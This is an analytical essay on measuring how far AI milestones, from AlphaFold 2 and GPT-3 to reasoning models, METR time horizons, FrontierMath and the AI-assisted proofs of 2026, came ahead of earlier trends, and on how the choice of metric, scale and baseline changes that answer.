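Perfect agreement with experiment isn't possible, because the experiments contain errors. In the organisers' report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at a score of about 90. About two thirds of the best predictions in 2020 scored higher.

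When predictions and experiments disagreed, the prediction was not always wrong. Most experimental structures come from crystals, in which neighbouring molecules press against one another and can bend exposed parts of the chain. One assessor examined 105 amino acids in regions where the best predictions differed from experiment and found that 64 were close to such contacts. For one protein whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, the best prediction fitted some of the raw measurements better than the published structure did. The Oxford account also describes a coronavirus protein in which AlphaFold 2 seemed to have misplaced a loop of 30 amino acids, until a newer experimental structure showed the loop in a position much like the predicted one.

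These problems are worst for the hard targets, which also tend to have the poorest experimental data. The best predictions scored about 95 on the easiest proteins and about 85 on the hardest, and the organisers could not tell whether the programs or the experiments caused the drop.

The ceiling on scores makes the size of AlphaFold 2's jump almost impossible to measure. One way to account for this is to calculate what fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling each program closed, much as the logarithmic scale does for ImageNet errors.

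| Scale | Years early, 1994–2016 baseline | Years early, 2016–2018 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GDT score | 28 | 0.7 |
| Logarithm of the shortfall from 100 | 84 | 3.5 |
| Logarithm of the shortfall from 90 | 149 | 7 |

If the true limit for hard targets is 88, the last figure rises from seven years to ten, because AlphaFold 2 would be only one point short. A two-point error in the limit is well within the uncertainty, so none of the figures in the bottom row is very reliable. The raw score probably understates the jump, though, because it doesn't count accuracy that the experiments can't confirm.

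The assessors judged the 2020 targets the hardest to date, so easy proteins do not explain the result. Cheating was a more serious worry. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that an assessor remarked, before the organisers revealed who had made the predictions, that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. But one of the targets was a protein whose structure Andrei Lupas's laboratory had failed to solve for close to a decade, so there was no known structure to copy. AlphaFold 2's prediction enabled the laboratory to solve it.

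### The other groups

The gap to second place was also far larger than in 2018. The first AlphaFold had the best prediction for about a third of the proteins, while other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets. On the hard targets, AlphaFold 2's median score was 25 points above that of the next best predictions, which was therefore about 62. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the programs by TM-score, a different scale that runs from 0 to 1. On hard targets AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84, David Baker's group 0.61 and Zhang's server 0.56.

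DeepMind's rivals had therefore needed two years to match the first AlphaFold, even though the best of them had adopted many of its ideas. Outside DeepMind, the best score on hard targets had risen from about 40 in 2016 to about 62 in 2020, or 5.5 points a year. At that pace, closing a 25-point gap would have taken another four and a half years.

The other groups caught up much sooner, because they could use AlphaFold 2 itself. At the 2022 contest, the most successful approaches incorporated it. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Zhang told Nature, in *After AlphaFold*. The catch-up is therefore poor evidence of how soon anyone else would have found the method.

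*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a small improvement on single proteins from 2020 to 2022 and almost none from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 Yang-Server, which was built on AlphaFold, scored slightly higher than DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. A public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score as AlphaFold 3 but made more bad predictions. Scores are now so close to the ceiling that the contest can no longer show whether AlphaFold 2 changed the rate of progress or only raised accuracy once.

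Predictions of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together, improved little in 2020. Their accuracy rose greatly in 2022, after entrants adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes, though there is still room for improvement. There has been no similar jump for RNA, a different kind of chain molecule. As of 2024, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, probably because there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from.

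## Language models and the mathematical results of 2026

Language models have never had a single contest like CASP, but for years researchers scored most of them on one quantity, how well they predict text. A language model is a network that learns to guess the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. To test it, researchers take a text it has not seen and note the probability *P* that it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is the typical value of 1/P:

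perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 words. Lower perplexity is better. Training reduces the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a logarithmic scale suits this measure.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, could write several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, from May 2020, could also attempt a new task from a few examples in its input. Both seemed like leaps to many people. Researchers had long measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles, so there is a record of results from before either model.

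| Date | Model | Perplexity | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Large recurrent network (Zaremba and colleagues) | 78.4 | – |
| September 2018 | Best result before GPT-2 | 46.5 | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | 3.0 |

The last column uses the logarithmic scale and the rate from 2014 to 2018, when perplexity fell by about 12% a year. If GPT-2 counts as part of the earlier trend, GPT-3 was only 1.9 years early.

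The comparison isn't fair, because the older models learned from the Treebank's own training text of about a million words. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, which helped on some texts and hurt on others. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reports a perplexity of 42 on a set of shuffled single sentences, worse than the record of 22. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut the perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6, but the share of words it guessed right rose only from 59% to 63%.

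Larger models also improved in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when the model, its training data or the computing power used in training grows. Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), fitted this curve to their own models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

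Multiplying the computing power used in training, *C*, by ten cuts the loss by about 10%, whether the model is small or large. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and its loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. But a law of this kind relates loss to computing power, not to time, so a company that suddenly spent far more on one model could stay on the curve and still get ahead of the trend over time.

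The curve can also move. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. Using the same computing power, DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of its largest on over four times as much text, and the smaller model did better.

The gains in what people could do with the models look more abrupt. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU points and GPT-3, after seeing some examples, scored 39.2. Specialised systems that had learned without any paired translations already scored about 35, so this was a large gain for general language models but a much smaller one for translation. The jump in arithmetic was sharper. Brown and colleagues' second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit additions right about half the time, and GPT-3, with 175 billion,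 got essentially all of them right. On three-digit additions, the score rose from under 10% to 80%.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a broad multiple-choice exam, for example, models scored no better than chance until their training used several times 10²³ operations, and then did much better.

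Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether the scoring had created these curves. Many of the tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer takes ten steps, and a program has the same chance of getting each step right regardless of how it does on the others, its chance of a perfect answer is that chance raised to the tenth power.

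| Year | One step right | Steps right out of ten, on average | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

In year 4, the program's chance of getting one step right rises by ten points, as it does every year. But the share of perfect answers rises by 24 points, after averaging 3.5 points a year until then. By AI Impacts' method, that is 6.8 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 5.8 years. There is no jump in either the chance of getting one step right or the logarithm of the last column.

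Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden improvements became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They could even make image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

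Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that some multiple-choice tasks, which have no chain of steps, also showed sudden gains. Wei later added that partial credit is of little use to someone who wants to know what 15 + 23 is. That seems right for many practical tasks. A program with one bad line may not run, so users see a model go from useless to useful at coding even if its underlying skill rose steadily.

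In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their scores as the loss fell. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each particular wrong answer. But in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about a hundred public models and could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from the performance of weaker models.

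This debate is about how scores change with model size. An emergent ability appears as a jump over time only if developers move quickly from models below the size threshold to models above it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to reduce the effect of any single test is to combine many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical idea comes from educational testing, and Epoch uses it in this form for a similar index of mathematics:

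probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the analysis of image recognition. Because every model shares some tests with others, the fit puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never run on the same test. Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

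The best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to early 2025. A second trend starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learn to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year.

The switch also came with a small jump. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6, up from the previous record of 130.0 set twelve weeks earlier. At the old rate of 6 points a year, o1-mini was less than a year ahead of trend. Fitting only the record-setting models up to that date gives an old rate of 3 points a year, which puts o1-mini two years ahead. Its score is uncertain, from 133 to 138, so the full range is a little wider than these two estimates.

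The change of slope matters more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The trend from before reasoning models, extended to that month, would have reached about 146, so the model was more than four years ahead of it. No single release had been more than about two years early. ImageNet's winners pulled away from their old trend in a similar way after 2012.

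Fable 5.2 also scored about six points above the newer, faster trend, which put the best model at about 168 that week. At the current rate, six points is about five months of progress. The score is at the upper edge of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall, and Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of slope on the main index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizons and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On the first three, the best fit was two separate lines, with a jump at the first reasoning models and progress two to three times as fast afterward. WeirdML followed one straight line. Its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools,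 conditions that recent training has not focused on, but its record from before reasoning models is also only about a year long.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, so developers can train models on them by trial and error with little human help. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI earlier dated it to April 2024, before any reasoning model came out, and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis used scores back to 2021, and Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain.

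Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Epoch's index has also followed a fairly straight line since September 2024, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's index does differ from Epoch's, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that this is because they contain different tasks. He thinks Anthropic's has more coding tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

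### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(k × (log h − log t))

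Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the horizon, and *k* is how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is 50%.

Horizons have grown exponentially, so progress is measured by how long they take to double. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs might produce a very large jump in 2025, but concluded in August that they hadn't.

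The largest recent step came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. That increase is 1.3 doublings, or nine months of progress at the historical rate, which puts Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of trend. But the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been anywhere from slightly behind trend to nearly two years ahead. METR had few tasks long enough to tell such models apart, and it had to guess how long people would need for many of them.

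The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

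However, doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through much of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so progress since then may have sped up more than the doubling times suggest.

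Measurement is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### FrontierMath and the forecasts it beat

Scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from almost nothing to nearly perfect in less than two years. The benchmark consists of hundreds of difficult, previously unpublished problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the harder ones take specialists hours or days. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, every model solved less than 2% of the problems. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set.

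Forecasters did badly on this and on several related questions.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon for 80% success | Most forecasters on the same panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
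| METR horizon for 50% success | Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most people on the panel, and the score still came more than three years earlier than he expected. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have been more accurate. From 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, the score rose by about 33 points a year. At that rate, the next 54 points would have taken 1.6 years, but they took about 0.7, so the 2026 result was roughly 0.9 years early. On a log-odds scale, which allows for scores changing slowly near 0% and 100%, it was only about four months early. This trend is based on a single interval, as it was for AlexNet, but it's hard to get an estimate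 close to ten years early from these figures.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A low score that keeps doubling therefore looks negligible until shortly before it becomes large.

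Some forecasts did not underestimate the pace of progress. Todd's estimate that METR's 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026 looked on track in October. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that critics considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

### The open problems

FrontierMath's problems have known answers. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

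On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. One result was a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use this algorithm in practice soon, because the gain is tiny, but he thinks the ideas in the papers could eventually lead to useful things.

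On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which sets a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The result was the subject of headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day. He adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

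MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge started with a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Why the proofs have no earlier trend

The number of Millennium problems solved with AI was zero until September 2026 and two by the end of November. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, which is impossible here because the earlier rate was zero. The same problem arises with any count that starts at zero, such as the number of scooters made by a new brand.

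Counting human and AI solutions together helps very little, because one earlier solution is too little to define a trend. People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003, three years after the prizes began. If the rate is one problem in the 26 years since the prizes began, the two solved within three months in 2026 came about 52 years early. If the rate is one problem every three years, as in the first three years, those two should have taken six years after 2003. They took 23, so they came 17 years late.

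The Fourier transform is a flawed measure for a different reason. Since 1965, the best method had needed a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, and the new one replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power just below 1. Because this growth rate had not improved for six decades, even such a tiny gain would count as an infinite jump relative to the trend.

Proofs are also scored as nearly all-or-nothing. If a proof needs a hundred steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the proof in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the proof in 37% of attempts. Real proofs aren't this simple, because a model can check its work, go back and try something else. Still, a modest, steady gain in reliability could take a model from producing no famous proofs to producing several within months.

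A useful test would need a scale with scores from before 2026. The mathematics version of Epoch's index is one candidate. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 in mathematics and 166 overall (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch could compare the mathematics score with those of earlier models. But FrontierMath has few unsolved problems left, so the index will not reliably distinguish a model that can only just solve its hardest problems from one that can do far more.

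A fixed list of open problems would avoid that ceiling for longer. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI could run its models from 2024 and 2025 on the same problems, with the same computing power and no human help, to see whether scores rose gradually, say from 2% to 5% to 9%, or jumped from zero. Those models finished training before the solutions existed, so they couldn't have memorised any. Even if the earlier models scored zero, a score for partial progress would be needed to tell whether the latest model made a real leap or each model had come a little closer than the last.

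## How the choice of metric and baseline changes the answer

How early each of these milestones came depends on the metric, the scale and the baseline. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the main calculations for each case. The confidence column is a judgement about how long, regular and comparable the earlier record is.

| Case | Metric | Earlier record | Years early, low | Years early, high | Faster progress afterwards? | Confidence |
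|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Rybka 3 (2008) | Elo rating | 23 years | 4 | 5 | No | High |
| Chess, Stockfish's neural network (2020) | Elo rating | 3 years | 0 | 4 | No | Fairly high |
| Speech recognition (2011) | Word error rate | 9 years, then a 7-year gap | 0 | 5 | Perhaps | Medium |
| AlexNet (2012) | Top-5 error | 1 year | 2.5 | 17 | Yes | Low |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Elo rating and rank | 18 years, patchy | 0 | 8 | Yes, for two years | Medium |
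| Machine translation (2016) | BLEU | 2 years on the same texts | 1 | 15 | Hardly | Medium |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Elo rating | As for AlphaGo Fan | 4 | 14 | Unknown | Low |
| AlphaFold (2018) | GDT | 22 years, mostly flat | 0 | 20 | A little | Medium |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | GDT | 24 years, mostly flat | 1 | 28 | Unknown, score near its ceiling | Low |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Perplexity | 4 years | 2 | 3 | Unknown | Low |
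| First reasoning models (2024) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 18 months | Under 1 | 2 | Yes | Medium |
| FrontierMath (2026) | Share of problems solved | 1 year | 0.3 | 0.9 | Too early to tell | Low |

None of the low figures is above four years, but five of the high ones pass the ten-year threshold. All five depend on a period of slow progress. AlexNet's high figure uses the rate of progress from the last two years of the older vision methods. Translation's leaves out the syntax-based systems, which had been improving fastest, and the AlphaFold figures include the long stagnation before 2014. AlphaGo Zero's starts from 2015, so it doesn't subtract the years when Go programs had stalled.

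### The scale and the thing measured

Even with a long record, the choice of scale can change the answer greatly. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy compared chess programs' Elo ratings with an exponential version of the same ratings. One such version replaces a rating R with 10^(R/400), so that a program with twice another's value has twice its expected score when the two play each other. Steady Elo gains, which form a straight line on the ordinary scale, become a curve that rises more and more steeply on this one.

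If we ignore the curve and take a linear rate from the SSDF ratings of 1984 and 2007, Rybka 3, which was about four years early in Elo, looks 108 years early. Even an ordinary year's gain of 57 Elo points would look eight years early. AI Impacts would avoid this mistake because it treats a curve that clearly bends upward as exponential.

Some trends are hard to classify as linear or exponential, so some measured jumps may come from extrapolating the wrong curve. Grace used Royal Navy warships as a baseline for the *Great Eastern*. Extrapolating linear or exponential growth in their size gave eight discontinuities on one measure and eleven on another, while fitting a hyperbola gave none. Across the investigation, ten trends looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten contained jumps. The twenty trends with one consistent shape were about half as likely to contain any.

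The answer also depends on whether the metric covers overall performance or a single feature. Sixteen of Grace's trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, and they averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. A builder can push one feature a long way by giving up others. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired higher than any earlier weapon, but it had a small payload and could only hit targets the size of a city. Scores such as top-5 error and GDT are closer to measures of overall performance on their tasks, so on this evidence they should jump less often.

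Progress may also slow as it nears a ceiling. The CITP post cites Ken Regan's estimate that perfect chess would have a rating of about 3600, and AlphaZero may have been around 3500 at the time. At 50 points a year, that left room for only a couple of years of growth. Stockfish's later gains in slower games did shrink, though frequent draws may explain part of that. Near a ceiling, a calculation based on the old rate overestimates expected progress and makes a new result look less early than it was.

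### How errors in the rate spread

AI Impacts calculates the earlier rate of progress from two results, so an error in either one affects its estimate of how many years early a new result came. Suppose the record on a test had been rising by two points a year and stood at 44 last year. If a new program scores 56 this year, its gain of 12 points equals six years of progress at the earlier rate. Only one year has passed, so the result is five years early.

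Suppose each of the two earlier scores could be off by one point in either direction. If the later one should have been 43 and the first should have been a point higher, the true rate was slower and the gain larger. The opposite errors make the rate faster and the gain smaller.

| Length of the earlier record | Earlier score | Last score | Years early, lowest | Years early, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
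| 2 years | 40 | 44 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| 5 years | 34 | 44 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 20 years | 4 | 44 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

With the two-year record, a one-point error is enough to push the jump past the ten-year threshold. The range is also lopsided, because dividing by a rate that is too low changes the result more than dividing by one that is too high by the same amount.

If the errors in the two scores are independent and typically of size *e*, the relative error in the rate is roughly

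√2 × e / (last score − earlier score)

The effect of errors on a trend depends on their size relative to the total progress in the record. The best SSDF rating rose 1,304 points from 1984 to 2007, so errors of 20 points at each end would change the yearly rate by only about 2%. ImageNet's winning error fell 2.4 points between the two contests before AlexNet, so errors of one point would change that rate by about 60%. Ordinary measurement error in ImageNet was much smaller than a point, but the absence of a strong team could easily have changed the winning error by a point.

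The effect is most extreme when earlier progress had nearly stalled. If the record in the example had been rising by half a point a year, the same score of 56 would be 23 years early. At a tenth of a point a year, it would be 119 years early, a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms, even though the program is equally good in both cases. The number of years grows without limit as the old rate approaches zero.

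Suppose instead that the record rose from 40 in 2000 to 44 in 2002, stayed there through 2011, and reached 56 in 2012. At the 2000–2002 rate of two per year, the gain of 12 would have taken six years. It took ten, so the program is four years late. At the average rate from 2000 to 2011, the gain would have taken 33 years from 2011, so the program is 32 years early. The rate during the stall was zero, which makes the program infinitely early. AI Impacts' usual practice gives the first answer.

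### Prediction intervals and break tests

Statisticians would usually start with the scatter in the record. They would fit a line to all the earlier results and calculate a range that should contain the next one 95% of the time:

predicted score ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here *s* is the typical distance of the results from the line, *n* is the number of results, *x* is the year of the forecast and x̄ is the average year of the earlier results. The multiplier *k* is about 2 for a long record but 12.7 for three results. The interval can't be calculated from only two results, such as the two winners before AlexNet, because a line fits any two points exactly and leaves no scatter to measure.

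The prediction interval and the number of years ahead of trend can give different answers about whether a result is a jump. Suppose the scores in five successive years are 40, 43, 43, 47 and 47. The fitted line rises by 1.8 points a year and predicts 49.4 for the sixth year, with an interval from 44.3 to 54.5. A score of 56 is outside the interval, although it is less than four years ahead of the line. If the scores have the same scatter but the line rises by only 0.2 points a year, the interval is 39.5 to 49.7. A score of 49 is then inside the interval, even though it is 22 years ahead of the line.

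Grace did the same thing informally when judging which jumps were robust. The Fairey Delta 2, a British aircraft, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of a long and regular trend, and Grace counted it as robust. The Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan was 56 years ahead of the trend in bridge spans, but the earlier data were so uneven that Grace didn't count it as robust.

A structural-break test can use the results that came afterwards as well. One version fits

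score = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × t

where *t* is the number of years since the suspected break, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient *c* is the size of the jump and *d* is the change in the yearly rate. The Chow test, a standard test of this kind, checks whether separate lines for the two periods fit much better than one line for both, after allowing for the fact that two lines always fit at least as well.

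A Chow test for a break at AlexNet, run on the logarithms of the ImageNet winners' errors from 2010 to 2017, gives a value of 0.9. The usual 5% standard requires a value above about 9.5. A single line on which the error falls by a third every year fits almost as well as separate lines before and after the break. This doesn't prove that 2012 was ordinary, because seven results, with only two before the break, could hardly produce a significant value. But the winners' scores alone can't rule out that 2011 was merely a slow year.

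Prediction intervals and break tests both assume that results scatter independently around the trend line, but a record stays in place until somebody beats it. An analyst who tries many possible dates for a break will also find a convincing one by chance more often than the 5% standard implies. Both methods work best for long data series such as the chess ratings, where there is already the least doubt. For short series, the range in years is probably the most defensible answer.

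### Jumps and changes of slope

After a single jump, progress at the old rate keeps the field the same number of years ahead. After a change of slope, the lead keeps growing. If the old rate is *r*, the new one is *R*, and the jump itself was *J* years, the lead after *t* more years is

J + (R/r − 1) × t

If the rate of progress triples, a field gains two years on its old trend every year, so after five years it is ten years ahead even without an initial jump. The increase from 6 to 14 points a year on Epoch's index adds 1.3 years to the lead every year, which soon outweighs an initial jump of one or two years.

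Grace found that discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress often go together. Fifteen of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' investigation had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the intensity of the brightest artificial light had grown by about 0.5% a year before an argon flash in 1943 far exceeded the record. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

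Part of the overlap probably comes from the method. Suppose progress speeds up from two points a year to six, without any jump. A test one year later shows a gain that would have taken three years at the old rate, so the field is two years ahead of the old trend. If nobody runs a test for five years, the next result is ten years ahead and looks like a jump. The choice of baseline can also make jumps appear. The land speed record had no jump of ten years against a single line, but it had jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when AI Impacts treated it as several linear trends.

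Among the AI cases, AlexNet and the first reasoning models came at the start of periods of faster progress, while Rybka 3 and neural translation did not. In protein structure prediction, progress sped up before AlphaFold, with the contact predictions of 2014 and 2016. DeepMind's programs continued that faster trend and somewhat exceeded it in 2020.

### Constantin's survey of 2017

In 2017 Sarah Constantin, the blogger srconstantin of the earlier sections, compared progress in many of these fields with their earlier trends and found that deep learning had caused clear breaks only in image and speech recognition. The one break in the chess ratings, in 2008, had nothing to do with deep learning. AlphaGo played notably better than earlier Go programs, but Constantin didn't count this as a clear break because it also used far more hardware and data. Machine translation was ambiguous because the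 scores came from different tests. Atari games were also ambiguous because there were no results from before deep learning to compare with.

The survey also covered several language tasks that had not produced a famous milestone. Programs without deep learning had improved roughly linearly on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, until they matched the average applicant. Multiple-choice question answering had a break around 2006, but the neural networks that arrived in 2014 were not a sudden advance on the best programs of 2013. The best program for recognising paraphrases still used an older method.

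Constantin speculated that deep learning might be best suited to sights and sounds, perhaps because the networks resemble the parts of the brain that process them. Later results don't fit this idea well, because the clearest acceleration since 2024 has been in programming and mathematics, which involve symbols.

The division also looks weaker when the jumps are measured in years, because those in vision and speech were probably no larger than AlphaGo's. Constantin mostly judged breaks by looking at graphs, and a difference of a few years is easy to misjudge on a graph of a noisy or short record. Constantin was also unsure whether the gains in vision and speech exceeded what the extra computing power alone would have produced.

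### Straight lines found afterwards

Choosing a metric after the event is a deeper problem. Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes an exchange that began when a commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that this trend had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. The score didn't show in advance at what level a model would go from toy to useful. Gwern added that trends continue only because somebody finds a new method when the old one stops producing gains. Go programs based on tree search alone had stagnated, and by 2021 they still couldn't approach the best human players.

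Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the argument from smooth trends to a shell game. In his account, the abilities people care about arrive in jumps, and somebody then points to a different quantity that rose smoothly and tells everyone to expect gradual progress in the abilities. He thought people might be able to find smooth trend lines even as the world ended. One comment on the essay made the more general objection that somebody who is free to choose the metric, group and period will always find a straight line afterwards. For example, AlphaGo's rating may have risen steadily inside DeepMind, but outsiders saw only a few finished versions.

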